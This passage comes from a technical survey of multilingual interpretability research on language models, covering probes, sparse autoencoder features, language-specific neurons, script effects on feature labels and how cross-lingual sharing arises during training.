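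Chi and colleagues then asked whether the model also distinguishes types of dependency, which the probe had not learned from labels. For every linked pair, they calculated the difference between the two words' vectors,

$$v = B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dependent}})$$

and plotted these differences in two dimensions. Subjects, objects, adjectives and other types formed groups that largely matched the labels of Universal Dependencies, and pairs from different languages fell into the same groups. In the model with untrained layers, the groups mostly reflected individual words, such as "for" or French "pour".

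The types emerged without labels, but the linked pairs came from the annotated trees. BERT also predicts masked words instead of generating text token by token, so its hidden states can draw on words later in the sentence.

### Features for number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied two text-generating models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, in 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's middle layer, using mostly English text. They also trained a separate probe on that layer for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as past tense in German, using labels from Universal Dependencies.

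They estimated how strongly each feature influenced a probe's answer and kept the 32 most influential features for each probe. To make the estimate, they multiplied the slope of the probe's score with respect to the feature by the change in the feature's activity between two inputs, which is much faster than patching every feature separately. Up to half of the selected features were the same across languages. One feature was among the top 32 for all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

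When the researchers removed every feature on at least two languages' lists, the average accuracy of Llama 3's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features shared by many languages accounted for most of the fall. This is more informative than the fall itself, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on these probes.

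Changing the model's output is a stronger test. The researchers had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they raised a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal activity. This often changed the intended property, such as tense from present to past, and seldom changed the others. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and some edits produced nonsense. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the text, so a feature's influence on a probe is not a reliable guide to whether the model uses it when writing.

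The SAE's English training text does not explain why the same features respond to so many languages. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that BLOOM learns features for single languages early in training, and that these later merge into shared ones. The features here may have formed in a similar way.

### Interventions in more languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided SAEs and probes. They trained interventions directly on the model's choice of words, in 15 languages and four models. For number, they used pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which continue with "is" and "are". They searched for a single direction $a$, of length 1, such that copying only this part of the hidden state from one sentence to the other changes the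 verb:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \bigl((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot a\bigr)\,a$$

They then tested the directions across languages, for instance by using one learned in English to change the verb in Italian. This worked for number agreement, for the choice between "he" and "she", and for questions such as "I know what she saw". The same edits had significantly less effect on the choice between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and on the other two constructions. Most edits also carried over to grammatical words that had not been in the training pairs, so the directions do more than link one word with its translation.

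Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Such languages also tend to share more tokens and more words of common origin, and the researchers could not separate these influences. Their sentences came from templates, and the method tests only the contrast they chose. Arabic, which was not in the study, has a separate form for exactly two. A direction that separates singular from plural in English might fail in Arabic, but that failure would not show how the model represents the form for two.

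Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, asked which attention heads matter for verb endings in 29 languages. They patched one head at a time and compared the maps of important heads across languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had maps similar to each other's, and less similar to those of languages whose verbs do not. English was in between. Its third-person singular, where the verb takes an "s", was closer to the first group than its other forms were.

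One would expect this if models reuse the same heads wherever a language requires the same operation. However, each prompt began with a phrase like "Conjugation of the verb" and named the tense. The heads identified may therefore be ones that reproduce verb tables, which are common in language textbooks, and may not include all the heads that handle agreement in ordinary sentences. Also, only four of the languages had no agreement.

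Some interventions do not transfer easily between languages. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, found that classifiers for gender carried over well from one language to another, but a procedure trained to remove gender from one language did not easily remove it from others. They found that the representation of gender had several components shared across languages and others specific to each language. This is compatible with the results of Boguraev and colleagues, because changing one shared direction can be enough to alter a word, while removing information requires finding every direction that carries it.

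### Word order in translation

Grammar also determines where words go. In the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, the output language was settled before the concept. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order to this sequence. One prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and stops after "J'ai vu la", where the next word should be the noun "voiture". The other asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and stops before the adjective "rode". Copying a hidden state from the Dutch prompt into the French one had these effects in Llama 3 8B:

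| Layer of the patch | Next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Everything |

Word order changed before language in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama 3 on the dataset with different orders of subject, verb and object, both changed at layer 14. The separate effect of word order was generally modest, and negligible in mGPT.

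The logit lens gave a similar result when Llama 3 translated "red apple" from German into French. In the middle layers, English "apple" ranked above "red", although English would put "red" first. This is further evidence that the model does not compose an English phrase and then translate it. However, the patch does not show how much grammar is involved, because at layer 14 the model may only have determined whether to name the colour or the object next.

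### Whether researchers find their own categories

A structural probe learns from trees that linguists drew and then produces similar trees. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) points out that the main difference between such a probe and a parser, a program built to draw these trees, is the researcher's intent. The objection is that the analyst supplies the categories and the model only contains enough information to reproduce them.

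Researchers can choose between different schemes for labelling dependencies. *English-Bhojpuri SMT System* (2019) describes two: Universal Dependencies, whose labels build on the earlier Stanford Dependencies, and one based on Pāṇini's Sanskrit grammar. Researchers also decide what counts as a word. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of averaging the hidden states of a word's tokens before probing, so the probe never has to find word boundaries. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) looks for units from a different theory of grammar, but still measures them with a probe trained on Universal Dependencies trees.

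Control experiments address part of the objection. Hewitt and Liang's random tags show how much a probe can memorise, and the untrained layers in Chi and colleagues' study show how much it can recover without learned structure. The 24-percentage-point gap between trained and untrained layers must come from training. But a probe for Pāṇini's categories might pass the same tests, so passing them does not show that Universal Dependencies is the model's own scheme.

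Interventions on the output can also mislead, though they are harder to dismiss than probes because the model itself has to produce "are" instead of "is". In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a feature in the small English model Pythia-70M that consistently produced plural verbs when they raised it. They then measured its normal activity after openings like "The man that the dog sees", where the next verb must agree with "man". The feature followed the number of "dog" instead, so the model does not use it for this kind of agreement. They now also require a feature's normal values to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences.

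There is better evidence that language models use grammatical number than that they use dependency types. Researchers have changed models' verb choices in many languages by editing the models' representation of number, but Chi and colleagues do not claim that BERT uses the dependency groups they found.

Those groups do provide another kind of reply, because some of them depart from the textbook. If the analysis only returned the labels that people had put in, the groups should match Universal Dependencies exactly. Chi and colleagues found several differences:

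| Universal Dependencies | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|
| One label for adjectives that modify nouns | Separate groups before and after the noun |
| One label for determiners | Separate groups for "the", "a", possessives and demonstratives |
| Negatives such as "not" count as adverbs | Negatives form their own group |
| "Who" in "the man who is hungry" and "that" in "I know that she saw me" have different labels | Both are in one group |

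Linguists also make some of these distinctions, while others seem to follow word order. For example, the model grouped phrases of time or place with subjects when the phrases came early in the sentence and with objects otherwise. But people identified the groups by eye, in plots made with t-SNE, a method that can make clusters look clearer than they are. A plot made with a simpler method showed no clear pattern.

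Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70M, nearly all the features that affected agreement were active for plural nouns and hardly any for singular ones, as if singular were the default. Textbooks usually treat singular and plural as two values of one category, and the researchers could test this difference by intervention. The embedding tables of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same imbalance.

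The effects of editing were less uniform. In sentences like the one about the man and the dog, removing Gemma's main plural feature from a plural subject closed 56% of the gap to the singular sentence's verb preference, while adding it to a singular subject closed 26% of the gap in the other direction. In Llama, removal closed 46% and addition closed 69%.

Pythia also has different features for different kinds of plural words. One is most active on plural words for people, such as "children" and "traders", another on those for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on those connected with art, learning and religion. Lamsiyah and colleagues expect a grammatical feature to track a contrast, such as singular versus plural, across different words. By that standard, these features mix grammar with meaning.

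The default singular may come from English, where plural nouns usually have an ending and singular nouns do not. Italian would be a good test because its singular and plural nouns usually both have endings, as in "libro" and "libri".

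## How models represent which language and script they are reading

A feature for plural nouns can be active on both English "books" and Italian "libri", but the model still has to continue each text in the right language. It has to infer that language from the tokens, which also depend on the script. Because most languages have only one common script, a unit that seems to represent Russian may just be responding to Cyrillic letters.

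### Neurons that are active for one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with particular languages, where a neuron is one of the numbers in the long vector inside an MLP block. They ran Llama 2 and other models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and measured the share of each language's tokens on which each neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. From these shares they calculated the language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which is low if a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. The formula is the one Harrasse and colleagues use for language entropy, except that it takes shares of tokens instead of counts of text sequences and does not divide by $\log L$. With seven languages, its maximum is therefore $\log 7$, or 1.95. Here are three invented neurons in a comparison of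 seven languages.

| Neuron | Active on French tokens | Active on tokens of each other language | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.23 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 1.95 |
| C | 6% | 0.5% | 1.23 |

Neurons A and C have the same score because the formula ignores how active a neuron is overall. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, but assign a neuron to a language only if its activation probability for that language is above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, that threshold was 51.5%, so neuron A would qualify for French and neuron C would not.

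This left about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Each language had between 4,980 and 6,154, except English, which had only 836. Some neurons belonged to more than one language. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of theirs, probably because the two languages have characters in common. Most of the selected neurons were near the input or the output. The second layer alone had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

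These counts depend on the rules for selecting neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages as well, reports that the method is very sensitive to its thresholds. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses cutoffs ranging from the lowest 1% to the lowest 5% of scores. The counts also depend on which languages are compared, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If Russian is the only language in the comparison written in Cyrillic, a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters will look specific to Russian.

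### Switching the neurons off and on

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Tang and colleagues set them to zero. This raised perplexity mainly in the language the neurons belonged to. They also had GPT-4 rate the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the average score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 4.18.

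The separation between languages was weaker in these answers than in the perplexity scores. French answers scored 4.19 normally, 2.50 without the French neurons and 2.57 without the Spanish ones. Removing the Spanish neurons therefore lowered the French score almost as much as removing the French neurons did.

In one example, the researchers switched off the neurons for simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe the view from Mount Everest. It answered in a mixture of English and traditional Chinese characters, and put Latin letters inside the mountain's Chinese name. Switching from simplified to traditional characters changes the script but not the language.

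Raising the neurons' activations had the opposite effect. Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. When the researchers raised each neuron's activation to its average for the language of the question, the model answered in that language more often.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
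| Neurons raised | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The quality scores rose slightly in every language except Vietnamese. The researchers also got a fluent Chinese answer to a Spanish question by switching off the Spanish neurons and raising the activation of the Chinese ones.

### Language features in sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues applied LAPE to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025). Because SAE features are rarely active, the researchers changed the selection rules. A feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its activation probability in every other language must be less than half of its highest.

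Of about two million features, 540 met the criteria for one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, unlike the neurons in Llama 2. Neurons in Llama 3.2 1B were distributed across layers similarly to its features, so the difference probably comes from the model or the choice of languages rather than the SAE.

The automatic labels for these features are often narrow. One Thai feature has a label about the word "Thailand", and two Korean ones have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But the selection rule requires each feature to be active in 98% of the examples in its language, so these features cannot only be about Thailand or King Sejong. The labels are based on a feature's strongest activations and may not describe what it does the rest of the time. When Andrylie and colleagues tested the labels on new text, 85% of the predicted activations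 were real, but the labels predicted only 64% of the activations that occurred. A "Japanese" feature was also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

To steer the model, the researchers multiplied each feature's direction by the feature's highest activity in their texts and by an adjustable strength $\alpha$, then added the result to the MLP output at every token position and in all layers at once. With $\alpha = -0.2$, perplexity rose mainly in the target language, and the damage to other languages was smaller than with neurons. Unlike switching a feature off, this edit subtracts the same amount even where the feature is inactive.

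With positive values of $\alpha$, the model wrote more often in the target language. In Python code, it kept the English commands and wrote only the text inside them in German (with a grammatical error). The features therefore do more than raise the probability of German words everywhere. Higher values changed the language more often but also produced more incoherent text.

Counting each language's active features in a text identified the text's language almost as accurately as fastText, a standard program for this task. The same method did poorly with neurons in Llama.

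### Where to steer the output language

Researchers usually choose the layer for such edits by trial and error. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes choosing it beforehand. For each of 21 languages, the method takes the average SAE activity on text in that language and subtracts the average for all the other languages. It then calculates how strongly these 21 difference vectors correlate with each other in each layer. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations, the two scores are

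$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

The paper interprets $f$ as a measure of how much the languages share and $s$ as a measure of how separate they are, and recommends layers where both are about 0.5. Its reasoning is that steering needs a signal that distinguishes the languages and enough shared structure for the model to continue fluently after the edit.

That interpretation of $f$ is doubtful. Each vector compares one language with all the others, so the vectors sum to zero when weighted by the amount of text, and they cannot all point in the same direction. A high $f$ shows that the languages differ mostly along a single line, not that they have much in common.

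The rule did choose useful layers, however. In the main test, the prompt asked for a translation of an English sentence into one language, and the edit pushed the model towards another. The best results came from the layers the rule selected, which were 14 and 23 in Gemma 2 9B and 13 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best layers changed when the prompt and the edit agreed on the language, with later layers working better in Llama and earlier ones in Gemma.

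The study also compared SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The multilingual SAEs gave better control of the language and better translations and summaries in Gemma, with smaller gains in Llama. Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama, hardly worked for steering at any layer, and its features separated the languages less well than the original hidden states did. Steering with SAE features can therefore fail because of the SAE, even if the model represents the language clearly. The comparison was only between SAEs, so it does not show that they outperform a simple direction in the hidden states, which did better on the benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe.

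### The same language in Latin letters

None of these experiments separates language from script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to do so by converting text in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters with a standard program. They searched for language-associated neurons and SAE features in the original text, then repeated the search on the romanised text. If the units represent a language regardless of its script, the two searches should find mostly the same ones.

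The units (neurons and SAE features) associated with a language mostly differed between its native script and its romanised form, with a Jaccard overlap typically below 0.3 in Llama 3.2 1B. The romanised languages also shared almost no units with English. Even removing the accents and other marks from the romanised text changed most of the units. Neuron overlap rose slightly in the middle layers, to about 0.3, while SAE feature overlap stayed low in every layer.

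Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, with a typical overlap of about 0.6. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units depend more on spelling and vocabulary than on grammar. However, LAPE selects neurons that are active on about half of a language's tokens or more, and such neurons are unlikely to depend on a particular word order. The overlap was especially high in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but these languages do not put spaces between words, so their results also depend on which pieces of text the program shuffled.

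Poor understanding of romanised text doesn't seem to explain the romanisation result for Russian, though it might for other languages. Verma and colleagues tested this by having the models translate romanised text into English, and scored the translations by their similarity to human ones (BERTScore). Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on romanised Russian and 0.75 on Russian in Cyrillic, so it understood the romanised version well. Yet the average overlap for this model was only about 0.25, up from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Romanisation lowered the translation score much more for Japanese, from 0.67 to 0.14, and for Hindi, from 0.72 to 0.42.

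The models use many of these units. The researchers took the neurons in Llama 3.2 1B that they had found only for Hindi in its own script and replaced their activity with the average for English. The model then often switched from Hindi to English. When they set the neurons that remained after word shuffling to zero, perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.8 times its original value, and the model produced words that began in the Hindi script and ended in Latin letters.

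Verma and colleagues conclude that the units that matter most are those that stay the same when the surface of the text changes. That conclusion fits the shuffling results better than the script results. In Llama 3.2 1B, editing the neurons common to both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5%, far less than editing those found only in the native script.

### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts Cyrillic text into Latin without losing information. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the SAE features active in five Gemma 3 models at the last token of 30 Serbian sentences, each written in both scripts. The average overlap between the two versions of a sentence was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. The overlap between versions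 rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. The table shows the average overlap across all layers of Gemma 3 27B.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
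|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

Changing the script therefore altered the active features less than rewording the sentence did. The English sentences and their Russian paraphrases shared only their meaning, but their active features overlapped three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

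Serbian takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. But the difference in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

### Why the two results differ

Verma and colleagues found that changing the script replaces most units, but Karne found that it leaves most features in place. Both can be right because Karne counted every feature active in a sentence, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that are unusually active for one or a few languages.

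In a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, a text activates about 22 features. If the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence share 19 features and each activates three others, their overlap is 19/25, or 0.76. If only the six unshared features pass the test for language-associated units, the overlap of the selected units is zero. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) similarly distinguishes the neurons that LAPE selects from all the neurons active in a language, and the full sets overlap much more between languages.

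The selection rules can also make a small change in a neuron's activity look like a complete one. With a 50% threshold, a neuron that is active on 55% of Hindi tokens in the native script and 45% in Latin letters is selected only for the native script.

The comparison languages changed too, because every language in the second search was in Latin letters. A neuron that responds to Latin letters was therefore active for all of them, so its entropy was high and LAPE could not select it. This may partly explain the near-zero overlap with English. Verma and colleagues also report an experiment on "only-native" neurons for English, although English text is the same in both searches. If they selected those neurons for English, the second search can have missed them only because the other languages changed.

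Karne also points out that models rarely see romanised text of this kind. People do write Hindi in Latin letters online, but with looser spelling than a conversion program produces. By contrast, a model has seen real Serbian in both scripts and may have learned to connect them. Llama translates romanised Russian well, which shows that it can understand an unusual spelling, but not that it processes that spelling the same way as a familiar one.

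The choice of tokens to measure may also matter. Karne used only the last token, which is usually a full stop and therefore the same in both scripts. At that point, attention can draw on the whole sentence. Verma and colleagues counted activity at every token, including fragments of words whose spelling differs completely between scripts. In Karne's tests, averaging over all tokens kept the four comparisons in the same order but no longer separated them clearly from unrelated sentences.

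The choice of model explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. When Karne repeated the Serbian comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and different SAEs, the overlap between scripts fell from 0.73 to 0.48. That is still well above the 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found for the closely related Llama 3 8B.

Running both measurements on the same model and SAE would separate these explanations, because the two main ones make opposite predictions. Serbian and Russian would make a good pair, because the languages are related but only Serbian is normally written in Latin letters. The other languages should stay in their usual scripts so that the LAPE scores remain comparable.

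| Explanation | Overlap of LAPE units, Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | Overlap of all active features, Russian in Cyrillic and romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of units | Low | High |
| Unfamiliar spelling | High | Low |

If both overlaps are intermediate, both explanations are partly right. Repeating the measurements at the last token and at all tokens would show how much position contributes. Selection seems the more likely main cause, because it can produce an overlap near zero even when most active features are the same. To test whether the model uses the shared features, researchers would also have to edit one that is active in both scripts and check whether the output changes in the same way for both.

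### Labels that fail in another script

Individual features can fail even when the average overlap is high. In the second part of the larger study, Karne tested whether a feature with a label such as "Olympic athletes" is active on the same content in every language. The labels were written by Claude Sonnet and taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features.

Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then used a language model to discard those with labels about spelling or language. The miss rate is the share of cases in which one of the remaining features was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

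| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate / Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on the English paraphrase (30.1% on average, against 7.3%). They also failed on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin, although the two versions match letter for letter. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature was active on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. At layer 16, the failure rates for the two scripts did not differ significantly.

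Someone using a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a model could not tell from the label that it might work less well in Serbian, and worse still when the Serbian is written in Cyrillic.

The factor of four probably overstates the gap between languages. Karne selected features that were already active on an English and a Russian version, which gave other versions in those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem because the selection used neither of them, so the factor of 1.35 is stronger evidence that script matters.

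The gap between languages was even larger in Gemma 3 1B, where the features missed 53.8% of the Serbian versions and 5.9% of the English paraphrases at the last layer tested. Karne has not repeated the label test outside the Gemma family.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in a model's training data. English makes up 40% to 45% of recent web pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put Serbian web text at about 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as these shares fall, but the figures describe the web, not Gemma's training data.

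Some of the misses also occurred simply because the label was wrong for the sentence. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands. In such cases, the feature was responding to something else in the English and Russian versions, so its absence in Serbian is weak evidence about the labelled concept.

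A miss also doesn't prove that the model has lost the meaning, and Karne did not check which features replaced the missing ones. Karne proposes giving labelling models examples in several languages and scripts, but has not tested this.

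## How shared structure appears during training

The next-token loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, so it doesn't directly reward representing English "rain" and French "pluie" in a similar way. Most of the models in the previous sections still share a good deal of structure across languages, and researchers have proposed four causes. Identical strings such as "Paris" and "DNA" have the same tokens in several languages, which could link the texts around them. A model with limited capacity might save parameters by using the same ones for several languages. Languages might be similar enough in structure that a model develops similar representations for each. Finally, stray translations in web text could directly connect words that have the same meaning.

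Alignment could lower the loss. For example, suppose a model has learned from English that words about umbrellas often follow words about rain. If training moves the embedding of "pluie" closer to that of "rain", the layers that make this prediction in English can help make it in French too. This works only if the same layers process both languages and the same pattern holds in French.

### Removing the causes one at a time

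In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Wu, Conneau and colleagues trained eight-layer BERT-style models, each on English and one other language. They then trained each model to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on the same task in the other language. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after each change.

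| Change | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| English from Wikipedia, other language from the wider web | 74.2% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| No shared tokens | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Separate layers 1 to 3 for each language | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Separate layers 1 to 6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Separate embeddings and layers 1 to 6 | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

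Removing shared tokens lowered performance by only about one percentage point on average, while separating six of the eight layers lowered it by 23. Shared parameters therefore mattered far more than shared tokens. Part of the larger drop may have occurred because the researchers adjusted only the shared layers during task training, and just two were left.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, invented a second language so that they could control its structure completely. Their "Fake-English" is English with 2,048 added to every token number, so it has the same grammar as English but shares no tokens with it. They trained a tiny BERT, whose hidden states have only 64 numbers, on a simplified New Testament in both languages. Their score measures how often the closest match for a word or sentence is its counterpart in the other language,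 and 1 is a perfect score.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate special tokens, such as the mask | 0.66 |
| No random replacement words, which can come from the other language | 0.68 |
| Separate position embeddings | 0.30 |
| All three of these changes | 0.12 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Much larger model with all three changes | 0.00 |
| Different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |
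| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

Most of these models still predicted masked words about as well as the original, so a model can be good at two languages without aligning them. The larger model had enough capacity to keep the languages apart, but its score fell to zero only when the researchers also removed other links between them. Limited capacity seems to encourage sharing but not to fully explain it.

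Reversing the word order had the largest effect of any single change. Dufter and Schütze suggest that BERT's absolute position embeddings are responsible, because the first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position varies with sentence length. Many current models encode relative positions instead, so the effect might be weaker in them. The effect was weaker in real text. When Dufter and Schütze trained a larger BERT on English, German and Hindi, reversing the German lowered accuracy on the German version of the inference task from 57% to 41%.

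The drop to 0.25 is harder to interpret. In the original setup, every sentence had an exact translation in the corpus. Giving each language a different half of the text removed these translations, but it also halved the text per language, and the model predicted words less well.

### Similar representations in separate models

If languages have similar structure, models trained on only one language each should develop similar representations. Suppose an English model represents "dog", "cat" and "stone" as (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2), while a German model represents "Hund", "Katze" and "Stein" as (−1, 3), (−1, 2) and (−2, 0). The numbers differ, but the distances between the words are the same, and turning the first set by 90 degrees gives the second. To look for such a match in real models, researchers solve

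$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I}\ \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' states for corresponding words or sentences. The condition on $W$ allows only rotations and reflections, which leave distances unchanged. Wu, Conneau and colleagues found that such a mapping aligned separate BERT models quite well, both for words and for sentences.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) repeated this with text-generating models in nine languages. They compared how each pair of models arranges the same sentences, using a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Average similarity was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentence pairs. Similarity was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Across all 36 language pairs, differences in syntax predicted similarity best (correlation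 −0.64). Similarity also grew with the amount of training text.

They then tested whether one model could use another's hidden states. They took a hidden state from the English model during a prompt about a country's capital, rotated it, and patched it into the German model during a prompt about a different country. They report that this usually switched the German model's answer to the capital of the country in the English prompt, although they counted any rise in that capital's probability as a success. The non-English models' training text was at most 0.1% English, so stray translations can hardly explain the result.

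These experiments are the best evidence that similar structure across languages is a cause of shared representations. They are also evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, because each model was trained on only one language. Anthropic's finding that a larger Claude model shares more features between languages than a smaller one is further evidence against it. But the separate models' representations could only be aligned with a rotation, which researchers needed translated sentences to find. A joint model has to align the languages during training, and sharing layers encourages this.

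### Adding translations or improving the vocabulary

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested the effect of translated training data at a more realistic scale. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the tokens. After training, the middle-layer states for a sentence and its translation correlated equally strongly in all four models, peaking at about 0.7.

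Models trained with different shares of translations differed only early in training. In one test, a steering vector made the models continue English stories in Finnish, and another language model rated how well the continuations fitted. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps, the model with 5% translations lost the least coherence compared with its normal Finnish continuations, and the model with none lost the most. The correlation measure showed no such early advantage, so only one test supports it.

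The 0% model may still have learned from translations. To keep the topics comparable, Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's text from the translation collections, so this model could have seen both halves of a pair in different places. They also did not remove stray translations from the web text. Their result is about the benefit of adding pairs. It agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that removing mixed-language documents hurt translation much more than understanding, though Leino and Tiedemann did not test translation itself.

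The training objective may matter more than the amount of translated text. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) trains Llama 3 8B to predict the words of a translation from a single vector for the source sentence, alongside ordinary next-token prediction. It reports that this balances alignment and fluency better than training with translation instructions.

Developers can also improve alignment through the vocabulary, but better alignment may not help models much. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models, each with a billion parameters and 16 layers. They trained each model on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English plus one of the others. All the vocabularies had 64,000 tokens, but some covered 419 languages and others only two. To measure alignment, the researchers counted how often a sentence's true translation had the most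 similar hidden state. In the English-German models, this share first reached 90% in layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary and in layer 10 with the two-language one. They also applied the logit lens to factual questions and found that correct answers appeared in earlier layers with a vocabulary for the five study languages than with the 419-language one.

They then measured how much adding English to the training data improved predictions in the other language, compared with a model that had seen the same number of tokens in that language alone. Adding English improved predictions in French, made little difference in German and worsened them in Arabic and Chinese, whichever vocabulary the models used. The average effect varied by only about half a percentage point between vocabularies. So a model can represent translations more similarly without learning more from the second language.

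### From single-language to shared units

To see when sharing begins, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed 200 word meanings, such as "earthquake", through the training of BLOOM-560M. They machine-translated English sentences with and without each meaning. For each language, they then selected the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished the two groups.

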